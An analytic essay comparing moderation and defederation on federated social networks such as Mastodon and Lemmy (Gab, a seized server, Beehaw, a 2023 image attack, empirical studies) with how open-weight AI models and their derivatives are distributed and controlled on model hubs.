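# Lessons from federated social network governance for open-weight model ecosystems

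## How federated social networks and open-weight models are distributed

A federated social network consists of many independently run sites, called *servers* or *instances*, each with its own users, administrators and rules. People with accounts on different servers can still follow and reply to one another because the servers exchange posts through a shared protocol, much as email providers exchange mail. The best-known federated network is the *fediverse*. Its servers run Mastodon (short posts, like Twitter), Lemmy (discussion forums, like Reddit) and similar software, and they exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub. Nobody operates the fediverse as a whole. On its website, Mastodon describes every server as an independent entity that makes its own rules and enforces them locally.

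An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model produces, and they are stored in ordinary files. Once a developer publishes those files, no central operator governs them, just as none governs a federated social network. Other people copy and modify them and publish the results, including versions that no longer refuse harmful requests.

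Fediverse administrators have dealt for years with the question of what one host can do about harmful material when nobody has authority over all the hosts. Hosts of open-weight models face the same question. Much of the answer depends on who holds a copy at each step of distribution and who can still reach it.

### The path of a post

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, adopted ActivityPub in January 2018. In *ActivityPub*, Lemmer-Webber, Tallon and colleagues (2018) explain the protocol using the example of two friends, Alyssa and Ben, who have accounts on different servers. Every account has an outbox for the messages it sends and an inbox for those it receives.

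When Alyssa writes Ben a note on a federated social network, her app places it in her outbox. Her server gives the note a unique identifier under the server's own web address and wraps it in a short record that lists Alyssa as its creator. The server then looks up Ben's account to find his inbox address and sends the record there. Ben's server adds the record to his inbox and normally stores its own copy of the note. When Ben opens his app, it reads from that copy.

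A public post travels the same way to more places. Alyssa's server delivers it to each of her followers, though it can make a single delivery to a shared inbox when many of them use the same server. If her followers are spread over 300 servers, up to 300 administrators have a copy of her post on machines that neither she nor her administrator controls.

The identifier lets those servers look up a post at its origin and confirm that the text matches, so they can detect posts forged in someone else's name.

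Administrators can act at both ends of this route, but their moderation applies only to their own servers. In Mastodon, an administrator who acts against a user on another server changes only the local copy of that user. Takahē, another program for running fediverse servers, works the same way.

The administrator of Alyssa's server can delete the post. Moderators at Hachyderm, a Mastodon server, do this with reported posts, and according to Hachyderm's *Moderation Actions and Appeals Process*, they can also delete attached images that the user uploaded to Hachyderm. The administrator can also suspend Alyssa's account. Mastodon then immediately hides her profile and posts, keeps the data for 30 days in case she and the administrator settle the matter, and then permanently deletes it. She has 20 days to appeal.

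Neither step reliably removes the copies on other servers. When a post is deleted at its origin, the origin server can send a deletion notice, and under the standard, receiving servers should comply. However, Lemmer-Webber and colleagues add that the protocol has no way to enforce remote deletion. One user filed a bug report, *hubzilla won't delete-activity-inbox on server 2 server communication*, after deleting a post on Mastodon that a server running different software, Hubzilla, kept online.

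Ben's administrator has a separate set of options. Against a single remote account, the administrator can *limit* it, which hides its posts from everyone on the server except its followers, or suspend it, which cuts it off. Against a whole remote server, Mastodon offers three levels of severity:

- **Reject media.** The server stops processing images and other files from the remote server but still accepts text.
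- **Limit.** The server hides every present and future account on the remote server from everyone but its followers, and turns each new follow from there into a request.
- **Suspend.** The server stores nothing from the remote server except usernames, and it breaks all follow relationships between the two.

The last of these is *defederation*, one server's decision to block all exchange with another. It breaks follow relationships between uninvolved users on the two servers, and Mastodon does not restore them if the administrator later reverses the decision. According to Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, the team that runs mastodon.social uses defederation when a server is itself the source of the trouble, for example when there is a pattern of harmful behaviour. People on the blocked server can still view posts from the blocking server unless the blocking server's administrator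 turns on an extra setting. The blocked server stays online and keeps its connections to all other servers.

Mastodon administrators can import a *shared blocklist*, a file of servers that other administrators have judged to be a problem, and remove entries before applying it. Some lists, known as consensus lists, add a server once a set share of observed servers block it. Individual users can also block an entire server for their own account without affecting anyone else (Hachyderm, 2024).

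### The path of a model

The developer of an open-weight model, often a company, trains it and uploads its parameters to a *model hub*, a site that stores and distributes models uploaded by others. Hugging Face is the largest hub. Civitai specialises in image generation, and ModelScope serves mainly users in China. The developer also uploads a *model card*, a page that describes the model and its licence.

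The developer has the most control at this point, when it can still withhold the model or restrict who downloads it. On Hugging Face, a person who wants a *gated* model must first share contact details with its author. This check is usually light because, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, approval is automatic unless the author switches to manual approval. Some authors do vet applicants. In a forum thread, *Gated Models*, a Stanford group that hosts medical models described asking for proof of ethics training and rejecting faulty forms. Either way, the gate controls only downloads from that page. Approved users receive ordinary files, and while a licence may forbid passing them on, nothing in the files prevents it.

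Many people who download a model change it, creating a *derivative*. Hugging Face recognises four kinds, including *fine-tuned* models, whose parameters have been adjusted through further training, and *merges*, which combine the parameters of two or more models into one.

An *adapter* is a small file of extra parameters that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one layer of the model is a table of numbers, *W*, with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million parameters. A LoRA adapter stores two much thinner tables, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), and the software runs the layer as *W* + *BA*. The two tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original layer. The adapter therefore takes few resources to make and is quick to share, but it works only with a copy of the base model.

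The fourth kind, the compressed or *quantized* model, stores each parameter with less precision. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a model of that size compressed to 3.9 gigabytes, little more than one bit per parameter, which runs on a laptop. Compressed versions can follow a release quickly. Official ones for Hy3, a 299-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, appeared within eleven days.

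Any of these derivatives can come with its safeguards removed. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. *Safeguard removal* alters a model so that it no longer refuses these requests but stays useful for other tasks. Uploaders often label such models "abliterated" or "uncensored". Other people can then compress, merge or further train the altered model, as they could any other.

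The original developer can do little about a derivative beyond complaining to the hub or invoking the licence. The hub can refuse the upload, put a warning in front of it or delete it under its content policy. But deletion stops only new downloads from that hub. People who already have copies keep them and can upload them elsewhere. Removing the original model does not disable its derivatives either, because a fine-tuned, merged or compressed model works without the original, and an adapter works with any surviving copy of its base.

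A host must recognise a derivative before it can act against it, and two kinds of record can help. The first is *lineage*, which shows which model a derivative was made from. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model in the model card, and the hub then links the two pages. *Model Cards* explains that the hub can work out the type of derivative, but the hub relies on the uploader to name the parent. Uploaders who want to hide a model's origin can leave the field empty, and even well-meaning ones leave it out. In 2024 a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, had to ask a prolific publisher of compressed models to add the base model to a version of Meta's Llama 3, in *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*. The publisher gladly agreed to include it from then on.

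The second is the *file hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and a match is strong evidence that two files are identical, so a hub that has deleted a model can detect an exact re-upload under another name without running it. But changing any part of the file changes the hash completely. If someone uploads a compressed copy of a banned model, or a copy with one altered parameter, its hash won't match the original's, and the host can't tell from the mismatch whether the two files are related.

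The last step is using the model, which people do in more than one way. Some run it on their own computers. Once they have downloaded it, they need no further contact with the developer or the hub, and neither can see what they do with the model or switch it off.

Others rely on an *inference provider*, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. If the model is gated, the customer may have to obtain access first. In *Deploy a Gated Model*, from the cloud company Exoscale, the customer accepts the licence on Hugging Face, creates an access token there and gives it to Exoscale, which uses it to fetch the files. Unlike the hub, the provider keeps some control over the model's use. It can stop running the model at any time, leaving customers without a copy unless they obtained one elsewhere. It can also limit what customers do with the model while it runs it. AWS's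 *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*, for instance, describes how a customer organisation's administrator can bar staff from fine-tuning gated models on Amazon's cloud service. These controls do not bind a customer who moves to another provider or downloads the model.

### How many models, and who distributes them

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful measurements. It uses Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025, and four of its nine authors work at the company. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day for each model and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models.

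A small group of models accounts for much of the download activity. The researchers identified the 200 most downloaded models of each week, which came to 2,875 different models over the whole period and made up 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026), in a spring report on its own platform, attributes that share to just 200 models, apparently a misreading of the weekly sampling.) A hub's staff could plausibly examine 2,875 models by hand. Nearly all the remaining downloads are spread across some 848,000 other models, where a dangerous derivative with a modest number of downloads would be much harder to notice.

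The distributors of models have also changed. Companies accounted for about 70% of downloads before 2022 and 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a new layer of intermediaries, who train no base models but compress, adapt and repackage other people's. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Compressed models grew from 1.1% of downloads among the most popular models in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Gated models made up less than 4%. Users therefore often get a model from someone other than its developer, and they seldom face access restrictions.

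Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since some software downloads the same models repeatedly during automated tests. The data also leave out models that were deleted or made private before the researchers collected them, which are likely to include many of the models that hosts found most objectionable.

Newer counts show that the number of derivatives is still growing fast. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. By August it had 151,448 and was gaining roughly 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models came second with 82,506. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, came third.

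Download totals have risen too, though they are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) put Qwen at more than 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, gives 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, with about 2 billion coming from Hugging Face in 2026. These totals are not directly comparable with the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues found for all models over five years, because they filtered out repeated downloads and the newer totals are raw counts. The gap between Qwen's 3 billion total and the 2 billion from Hugging Face shows that a good deal of distribution happens on other platforms, where Hugging Face staff cannot delete models.

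### Which parts correspond

Several parts of the two systems do similar work, though some of the pairings are loose.

| Fediverse | Open-weight models | Common ground | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Model hub | Stores material and sets rules for it | Doubtful: servers exchange posts automatically, while people carry models from hub to hub |
| Post | Model file | Copies end up beyond the author's reach | Doubtful: a model is a working tool that its holder can run and alter |
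| Administrator | Staff of a hub or inference provider | Can remove material and ban accounts locally | Close |
| Deletion notice | Removal from a hub | Leaves copies elsewhere intact | Fairly close, though hubs send no notice to people who hold copies |
| Post identifier | File hash | Singles out one item | Doubtful: an identifier leads back to the origin, while a hash only matches exact copies |
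| Defederation | A hub's refusal to carry models from a given source | Protects one host's users | Doubtful: hubs have no standing connection to cut |
| Reader's server | Inference provider | Decides what its users can reach | Doubtful: a user can download the model and do without a provider |

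## Gab, Baraag and the measured effects of defederation

Fediverse administrators decide on defederation separately, but in two cases a large part of the network defederated from the same server. One was Gab, a far-right social network that moved to Mastodon's software in 2019, and the other was a server whose domain the FBI seized in November 2026. Researchers have also measured how blocks affect people's posting and how the pattern of blocks across thousands of servers changes over a year.

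### Gab's move to Mastodon software

Gab launched in 2016 and sought out users banned from other social networks. In 2018 a man posted an antisemitic message there shortly before he killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Apple and Google removed Gab's app from their stores, and according to Vice's *The Nazi-Free Alternative to Twitter*, Gab also lost its web host, GoDaddy, and could no longer take donations through PayPal.

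Mastodon offered a way back onto phones. Mastodon apps let people log in to any Mastodon server, so if Gab ran Mastodon's software, its users would no longer need a Gab app. Gab announced the plan in May 2019. In a passage quoted in *Gab Will Become a Mastodon Fork* (2019), it promised access to app stores "whether Apple and Google like it or not". Vice dates the announcement of the completed switch to 4 July. (Mastodon's own statement, in a version revised later, puts the switch in early 2019, which does not fit with Gab still describing it as a plan in May.)

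Gab claimed more than a million accounts, which would have made it almost twice the size of the next largest Mastodon server, the Japanese-language Pawoo.net (The Verge, 2019). Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, disputed the figure because people had opened those accounts before Gab moved to Mastodon and nobody knew how many still used them.

Before the switch, one user asked Mastodon's developers to write a ban on Gab into the software, so that every server would cut it off automatically. Rochko told The Verge that he did not have that kind of control. Mastodon's licence, the AGPLv3, lets anyone run and change the code as long as they keep the same licence and publish their changes. In *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*, Rochko (2019) acknowledged that releasing the code under this licence meant giving up the choice of who could use it. Administrators of other servers could also have avoided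 a ban in the official code by declining the update or deleting the ban from their copies.

Mastodon's developers could exclude Gab from the services they ran themselves. They blocked it on their own server, mastodon.social, and kept it out of their public directory, which lists only servers that commit to moderating against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. Beyond those services, they could only try to persuade others. Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) describes how they urged other administrators not to federate with Gab and suggested that app developers block its domains.

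Administrators cut Gab off one server at a time. Gehl notes in *Fediverse Blocklists* that people coordinated the blocking with shared hashtags. About a week after the switch, Rochko said that all the administrators he knew had blocked Gab. That is one well-connected person's impression rather than a count, but The Verge also concluded that someone joining a major Mastodon server then would probably have no connection to Gab.

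Some users still faced harassment after the blocks. One administrator told The Verge that reports of people picking fights and harassing users, mostly over transgender issues, were increasing. The administrator also said that users had piled onto someone and accused them of coming from Gab after they misgendered another person by mistake. The administrators of another prominent server had noticed no activity from Gab.

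### What the app developers did

The apps mattered most to Gab, but independent developers make them, so Mastodon's developers did not control those either. Four of the six major apps listed on Mastodon's website blocked Gab in some way: Tusky on Android, and Toot!, Mast and Amaroq on Apple devices. A developer could block Gab by disabling logins to it or by refusing all content from its servers.

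Their reasons differed. John Gabelmann, who made Amaroq, wanted to avoid trouble with Apple, whose rules bar unmoderated hateful content. Shihab Mehboob blocked Gab in Mast after users asked for it, and Gab users responded with one-star reviews. Fedilab's developer blocked Gab in the free version of the app for fear of breaking Google's rules, then lifted the block, arguing that administrators and social network developers should make such decisions. The developer of another app, Subway Tooter, doubted that the app stores would punish apps for supporting Gab, since Gab users could open the site in a web browser.

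According to F-Droid's *Recent events on the forum*, the Android app store's maintainers decided against accepting an app from Gab itself, but they carried other apps whether or not they blocked Gab, provided that the apps did not promote it. Google also blocked Gab's own app from its store, citing hate speech (Dallimore, 2019, *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*).

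Gabelmann's caution looks reasonable in hindsight. About a year after Gab's arrival, Google threatened to remove Mastodon apps from its store because people could use them to reach servers full of hateful content. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that Google eventually left the apps up. Google could put pressure on every Mastodon user with an Android phone, including those on servers that had blocked Gab from the start.

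### How Gab's federation ended

Gab itself cut its ties to the few servers that would still exchange posts with it. By then, Rozenshtein writes in *Moderating the Fediverse*, blocks had left it almost entirely isolated, with more than 99% of its users interacting only with other Gab users. Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, cites a post that Rob Colbert made on Gab on 27 May 2020. Caelin's account in *Decentralized Social Networks vs. The Trolls* agrees, adding that Gab's chief technology officer announced the departure within a year of Gab's move to the fediverse. Caelin credits a dedicated movement of moderators, activists and developers with isolating Gab.

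The 99% figure is weaker evidence for that explanation than it appears. Gab's users had joined a self-contained site, and most might have kept talking to one another even if nobody had blocked them. Gab also never needed federation, since it had its own hosting, payment processing and domain. The blocks clearly made federation less useful to Gab, but its departure does not show how much of its isolation the blocks caused.

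Gab stayed online and kept using Mastodon's code after leaving the fediverse. In March 2021, after a security breach, Gab took its public source code offline. It then posted the code in a password-protected archive, which it did not update for seven months even as it kept changing the site. On 21 October, Mastodon's lawyers sent Gab a letter accusing it of breaking the licence, and Gab updated the archive the same day, according to Rochko. Mastodon's developers could therefore use the licence to influence how Gab shared its code, but not what its users posted.

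### The server seized in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators on the fediverse, responded to reports that the FBI had seized a server running Mastodon. Its *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) describes the server as hosting explicit and potentially illegal content but does not name it. Anders_S (2026) identifies it as Baraag.net in *FBI stängde stor Mastodonsajt*, a post on a Swedish blog about the fediverse.

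Public registration records confirm that on 18 November the domain began to point to federal seizure nameservers and the registry locked it against further changes. Browsers and other servers use nameservers to find the machine for a web address, so authorities who control them can choose what anyone using that address reaches. The reports also describe the seizure of the server itself, which domain records cannot confirm.

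IFTAS reports that 92.6% of the services it monitors block this server's domain, and that its shared blocklist included the domain before the seizure. Anders_S says that most of the fediverse had blocked the server for several years and that the seizure had no effect on the rest of the network. If that is right, the server stayed online for years after most other servers stopped exchanging posts with it.

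The 92.6% figure covers only the services that IFTAS monitors, which may not be typical of all servers, and it gives a server with five users the same weight as one with half a million. IFTAS also has an interest in the result, since it publishes blocklists and issued the statement partly to show that decentralised moderation works. Still, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for the true share to be below half. There is a more serious objection to IFTAS's claim that the server was already "invisible and inaccessible" to the vast majority of people on the social web, because anyone can open a blocked site in a browser.

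Rozenshtein had predicted that if a server hosted child pornography, mainstream Mastodon servers would all block it, and governments would quickly take it offline and prosecute its members. The seized server is an imperfect test of this prediction, because IFTAS describes its material only as explicit and potentially illegal. Administrators could block the server as soon as they objected to its content, whereas the FBI needed legal grounds to seize it. By Anders_S's account, years passed between the blocks and the seizure.

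A government can cause a server to close without seizing it. Rozenshtein gives the example of Switter, a server for sex workers that opened in 2018 and became the third largest on Mastodon. Its organisers shut it down in 2022 because they thought new online-safety and anti-trafficking laws in the United States, Britain and Australia were making it impossible to continue.

### What happens to users after a block

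Gab and the seized server were extreme cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened to them without the blocks. In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) looked for a fair comparison among more ordinary disputes.

In 2021 and 2022 the researchers ran a daily script that collected public posts and published blocklists from servers running Mastodon or Pleroma, a similar program. They dated each block to the day a server first appeared on another's list. They recorded 7,445 blocks and about 104 million posts, then discarded blocks they could not date exactly, as well as 1,347 that stayed on the public record for fewer than 92 days.

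The researchers studied active users who had replied to someone on the other server in the 91 days before a block, because these users were likely to notice it. They excluded accounts that had gone through blocks on more than one day. The final sample covered 214 blocks, with 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers.

People post less for many reasons, such as boredom or a holiday, so a drop in posting after a block is weak evidence that the block caused it. Colglazier and colleagues therefore paired each affected account with a similar one that had not gone through a block. They matched accounts on how much they had posted, how much of that was recent, how many replies they had sent, how many other servers those replies had gone to, and how many active accounts their home server had.

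They then used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the comparison group. On blocked servers, the median account posted 18.5 times in the week before the block and 13 times in the week after. The median among the matched accounts was 20.5 in both weeks. The effect for that fortnight is therefore

(13 − 18.5) − (20.5 − 20.5) = −5.5 posts a week.

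This subtraction isolates the effect of the block only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers found similar trends in the two groups before the blocks, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

Two weeks are a small part of the data, so the main estimates come from a statistical model that uses the 13 weeks before each block and the 13 weeks after it. The last column below converts the model's coefficients into percentages. Under the model, the true effect has a 95% probability of falling within the range in brackets.

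| Accounts on | Number | Median posts, week before and after | Matched accounts, before and after | Modelled effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked servers | 258 | 18.5 → 13 | 20.5 → 20.5 | −21% (−31% to −11%) |
| Blocking servers | 150 | 17 → 13 | 15 → 13 | −8% (−22% to +7%) |

Colglazier and colleagues estimate that defederation reduced a typical blocked-server account's activity from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6. This estimate excludes the general decline, which took the matched accounts to 22.8 posts a week. According to the model's coefficients, an account that went through both declines would make about 18 posts a week.

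Affected accounts on blocking servers showed no clear loss of activity compared with their matched accounts. Over the whole period, the affected accounts made a median of 54.5 fewer posts than before, and the matched accounts made 53.5 fewer. This is encouraging for administrators who worry that a block will drive their own users away. But with only 150 accounts, the estimate is imprecise, and the range in the table includes both a loss of about a fifth and a small gain.

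The researchers also tested whether people behaved better or worse after a block. They scored every post from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automated tool that estimates the probability that a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. On blocked servers, the change in the median account's score differed from the change among the matched accounts by 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance. On blocking servers, there was no difference.

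One likely reason is that users often do not know about the block. Neither Mastodon nor Pleroma notifies people on the blocked server that it has happened or why. They lose their follow relationships with the other server and their posts get fewer replies, but unless an administrator announces the block, they may never connect these changes with anyone's conduct. Many of them had probably done nothing wrong, since a block covers everyone on a server.

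The study's design limits what it can show about cases like Gab. Administrators often block a server before their users have any contact with it, and the study leaves those blocks out because it requires an earlier reply. It also leaves out accounts that went through blocks on different days, which would exclude most people on a server that hundreds of administrators block over several months. The effect of a mass block could be much larger than 21%, or it could be smaller if the server's users mostly talk to each other.

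The fall in posting may also overstate how much people withdrew. Someone who opened a new account on another server after the block would count as less active, even if they posted just as much. The researchers could see only public posts and followed accounts for only three months after each block. Perspective may miss the kinds of behaviour that lead to blocks on the fediverse, especially in languages it handles badly.

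### A year of blocks across 5,413 servers

*On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) studied the network as a whole. It combined daily records of which Mastodon servers blocked which others, from August 2023 to July 2024, with a single snapshot of which servers' users followed each other. Both kinds of data were available for 5,413 servers.

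About 932 servers issued blocks during the year, while about 4,848, or nine in ten, received at least one. A single block is therefore weak evidence about a server, and it may reflect a dispute between two administrators or a difference in taste. The seized server stood out because 92.6% of the services that IFTAS monitors had blocked it.

The overall pattern of blocking was stable. The researchers recorded about 45,000 blocks on an average day, with a low of about 36,000 in winter and a high of about 52,000. They report that roughly 98.6% of server pairs kept the same relationship from one day to the next.

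Part of that stability arises because the researchers held follow relationships fixed for the whole year, so the relationship between two servers could change only when one of them added or dropped a block. The 98.6% also cannot be a simple share of all pairs. The 5,413 servers form about 14.6 million possible pairs, and 1.4% of those is about 205,000, far more than the number of blocks in the data on any day. The figure is probably an average across the nine types of relationship that the researchers distinguished, such as mutual follows or a one-way block.

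Arregui-García and colleagues' other evidence of stability avoids this problem because it uses only the blocks. They counted the blocks each server issued and received every day. Individual servers moved up and down in the distribution, and new ones kept appearing among both the blockers and the blocked, but the overall distribution stayed close to what one would expect from a system in balance. Thousands of uncoordinated decisions thus produced a fairly steady division between servers that block and servers that others block.

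The researchers then simulated how a piece of information would spread across that division, passing from server to server along the follow relationships. They did not track real posts. They put every server that issued blocks into one group, including those that also received them, and put the servers that mainly received blocks into the other. Within a group, each informed server had a fixed chance of informing a neighbour. Information could cross between groups only after it had reached more than a set share of the receiving server's neighbours.

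In the version where informed servers always passed information on within their own group, information that started in the blocking group reached about 96% of that group, while information that started in the blocked group reached about 80% of that group. As the researchers raised the share required for crossing between groups, information stopped flowing from the blocked group to the blocking group before it stopped flowing the other way.

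Information stayed within each group partly because of the rule that made crossing harder, which the researchers chose on theoretical grounds. In a second simulation, they tested the effect of the blocks more directly by turning every block into an open connection. Information spread further overall, but it still did not pass freely between the groups. In the model, then, blocks account for only part of the separation, and the rest comes from who follows whom. That fits the doubt about Gab, whose users might have kept mostly to themselves without any blocks.

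Arregui-García and colleagues show that a minority of servers steadily block a much larger number of others. They conclude that decentralised moderation effectively isolates servers that break norms, but their data don't show what the blocked servers had done, and only a simulation shows how much less those servers' posts spread.

### Isolating a server and removing it

Defederation works well against harm that requires contact. If people on one server harass people on another, blocking the first server ends the harassment by that route. The evidence so far suggests that the blocking server's users keep posting much as before, though they lose their contacts on the blocked server. But the block applies only to that server's domain. One of Gehl's interviewees said trolls can buy a cheap domain, set up a new server and resume the abuse within 20 minutes. Somebody then has to notice the new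 server before anyone can block it.

Other harm can occur without any contact with the blocking servers. In 2019 Vice found a post in which a member of a militant network on Gab called on followers to attack the electric grid. A block by mastodon.social kept such posts from its own users, who were unlikely to act on them, but the people most likely to act were on Gab and could still read them. Similarly, illegal images on a server remain available to its users no matter how many other servers refuse to receive them.

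A server can be removed only by someone who controls something it depends on. Its operator can close it, as Switter's organisers did. A hosting company can stop serving it, though a determined operator may find another company, as Gab did after it lost GoDaddy. A government can seize the domain or the machine, though copies of the server's posts may remain on other servers. Administrators of other servers have none of these powers, even when they act together. They can make the server less useful to its members by blocking it, which shrinks its audience. This may be why people on blocked servers post less and why Gab gave up on federation.

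Harm that requires no contact is also the kind that matters more for model hubs, since a downloaded derivative works without them.

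## Server rules and illegal images on Lemmy in 2023

Administrators write rules for their own users and judge other servers by much the same rules. Two events on Lemmy in the summer of 2023 tested that arrangement. In June, a small server called Beehaw cut itself off from two much larger ones because its volunteers could not keep up with moderating those servers' users. In August, someone posted images of child sexual abuse to a popular community, and federation copied them to servers whose administrators had never agreed to host them.

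### Rules and sign-up policies

*Findings Report* (Kissane and Kazemi, 2024) examines how administrators and moderators govern their servers. It draws on interviews with 16 people from 11 teams and two advisers to IFTAS. The servers had from about 80 to just under 11,000 members, and all ran Mastodon or Hometown, a modified version of Mastodon. Kissane and Kazemi deliberately chose teams that take moderation seriously, so their findings describe careful practice. Most of the 29,000 or so servers online in 2024 were much smaller, and many had a single account.

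Who writes the rules depends on who runs the server. On some servers, one administrator or a small group decides everything. Others, such as Social.coop, are cooperatives whose members take part in decisions. Some teams set up a non-profit organisation as a compromise between the two.

The nearest thing to a common rulebook is the Mastodon Server Covenant, which Mastodon's developers introduced in 2019 as a condition for appearing in their public directory. It requires servers to moderate against racism and other prejudice. Its other three requirements concern reliability: daily backups, a second person with emergency access to the server, and three months' notice before a closure. A server that breaks the covenant can lose its listing, but it stays online and keeps exchanging posts with other servers. According to Kissane and Kazemi, newcomers get little further guidance because nobody keeps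 a record of how each server is governed.

A server's sign-up policy determines how many people its moderators deal with and how much they know about them. Anyone can create an account on a server with open registration. Other servers ask newcomers to apply, and some admit people only by invitation or are closed to new members. Kissane and Kazemi found that open registration tends to bring more members, less predictable growth and more moderation work. Teams can compensate by recruiting moderators, writing more detailed rules or investigating troublesome servers before their own users complain. Teams that screen newcomers can manage with fewer moderators and simpler procedures.

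In a federated network, one server's sign-up policy also affects the servers connected to it. Someone whom a strict server would turn away can open an account on a server with open registration and join the strict server's discussions from there. Several administrators told Kissane and Kazemi that most of their members' everyday reports of spam and harassment concerned users of very large, lightly moderated servers. This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers did not interview the teams running those servers.

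Kissane and Kazemi compare relations between two servers to diplomacy between sovereign powers, in which each server's only built-in means of pressure is to threaten to limit or suspend the other.

Administrators judge another server by what it permits and how much work its users cause. Beehaw's *on defederation*, last updated in September 2023, says the server blocks others that allow hate speech because it expects people who can post it freely on their own server to do the same on Beehaw. Beehaw also blocks servers whose users its moderators cannot manage with the tools they have. It says it does not block a server over political disagreement alone.

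### Beehaw cuts off two large servers

Lemmy is organised into communities, discussion forums that each belong to one server but are open to users of others. In June 2023 many people left Reddit in protest at its new charges for third-party apps, and Lemmy grew quickly. Two servers with open registration, lemmy.world and sh.itjust.works, took in many of the newcomers. Beehaw, a server with four administrators, was meant to be a safe and friendly place for its members. It defederated from both lemmy.world and sh.itjust.works in mid-June.

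Beehaw's administrators said that users of the two servers accounted for a disproportionate share of their moderation work. Open registration made trolling easy, and Beehaw now faced tens of thousands of unvetted people. The administrators also wanted to protect the site's atmosphere. They often calmed arguments before anyone broke a rule, which took time and some trust in the people involved. They stressed that the block was neither permanent nor a moral judgement on the other servers' administrators.

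Lemmy administrators could either ban users individually, which did not scale, or cut off a whole server. The software had no intermediate option like Mastodon's *limit*.

The block seriously affected users who had done nothing wrong, as Beehaw acknowledged. Beehaw's members lost access to communities on two of the largest Lemmy servers, and people on those servers lost contact with Beehaw's communities. The separation was also confusing because Lemmy.world users could still comment on their server's copies of Beehaw's communities, but nobody at Beehaw received the comments. Some people opened second accounts elsewhere to follow both sides.

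Critics accused Beehaw of reducing its own workload in a way that hurt everyone else. Beehaw's defenders replied that its members had joined because of the strict moderation. Both arguments are reasonable. Beehaw had no obligation to serve other servers' users, but when an administrator blocks a server, some of the harm falls on other people.

Beehaw's team soon spoke with the head administrator of sh.itjust.works, and they agreed to work together on better tools. But in August a Beehaw administrator said the tools had not improved at all and listed newly discovered faults. For example, when someone on another server reported a Beehaw user, Beehaw never received the report. A person banned from Beehaw could also keep posting to copies of its communities on other servers.

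Lemmy.world's administrators answered that they had banned 3,733 users and that Beehaw was still connected to other servers as large as lemmy.world had been in June. The Beehaw administrator replied that the root cause was probably lemmy.world's culture, and not necessarily its size. If so, better software would make lemmy.world's users easier to moderate but would not change how they behaved.

In its September policy, Beehaw said it still hoped to reconnect. In a later post, it said it was not confident in its continued use of Lemmy at all, because its team was spending more and more time working around the software. A year after the block, Beehaw had still not reconnected with lemmy.world. The administrators had described the block as temporary, but it lasted because the conditions for lifting it depended mostly on Lemmy's developers and the teams running the larger servers.

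### The August attack

In late August 2023 someone began posting child sexual abuse images to lemmyshitpost, a large humour community on lemmy.world. The administrators tightened registration, but the attacker could still post from accounts on other servers. After a day of deleting images, the administrators closed the community. They said that even ten moderators could not have stopped the attack and that it could have happened on any server.

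By then the images had spread. A Lemmy server receives new posts from a remote community once one of its users subscribes to it. When a post contained an image, the receiving server typically fetched it automatically and stored a smaller version, before anyone had looked at the post, so that its users could load the page quickly. An administrator whose server had one subscriber to lemmyshitpost could therefore end up with an illegal image on a machine at home without having visited the community.

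Removing the post did not reliably remove the stored file. Lemmy kept images in a separate program, pict-rs, and gave administrators no easy way to tell which file belonged to which post. Some administrators deleted every image their servers had stored over the previous day or so, including the harmless ones. Others stopped storing images or cut off lemmy.world for a time.

An administrator known as db0 published Lemmy Safety, a tool that used an AI model to scan a server's stored images and delete those that appeared to show child abuse. It did not need a list of known images, so it could detect new ones, but it also flagged some innocent pictures. Administrators who used it generally accepted these errors because the tool spared them from having to look at the images themselves.

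Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, though often only if the holder knew about them. In the United States, online services do not have to search for these images, but once they know of one, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards reports to the police. In 2023 they also had to preserve reported material for 90 days, which Congress extended to a year in 2024. EU law shields hosts from liability for illegal material they do not know about, as long as they act quickly once they learn of it.

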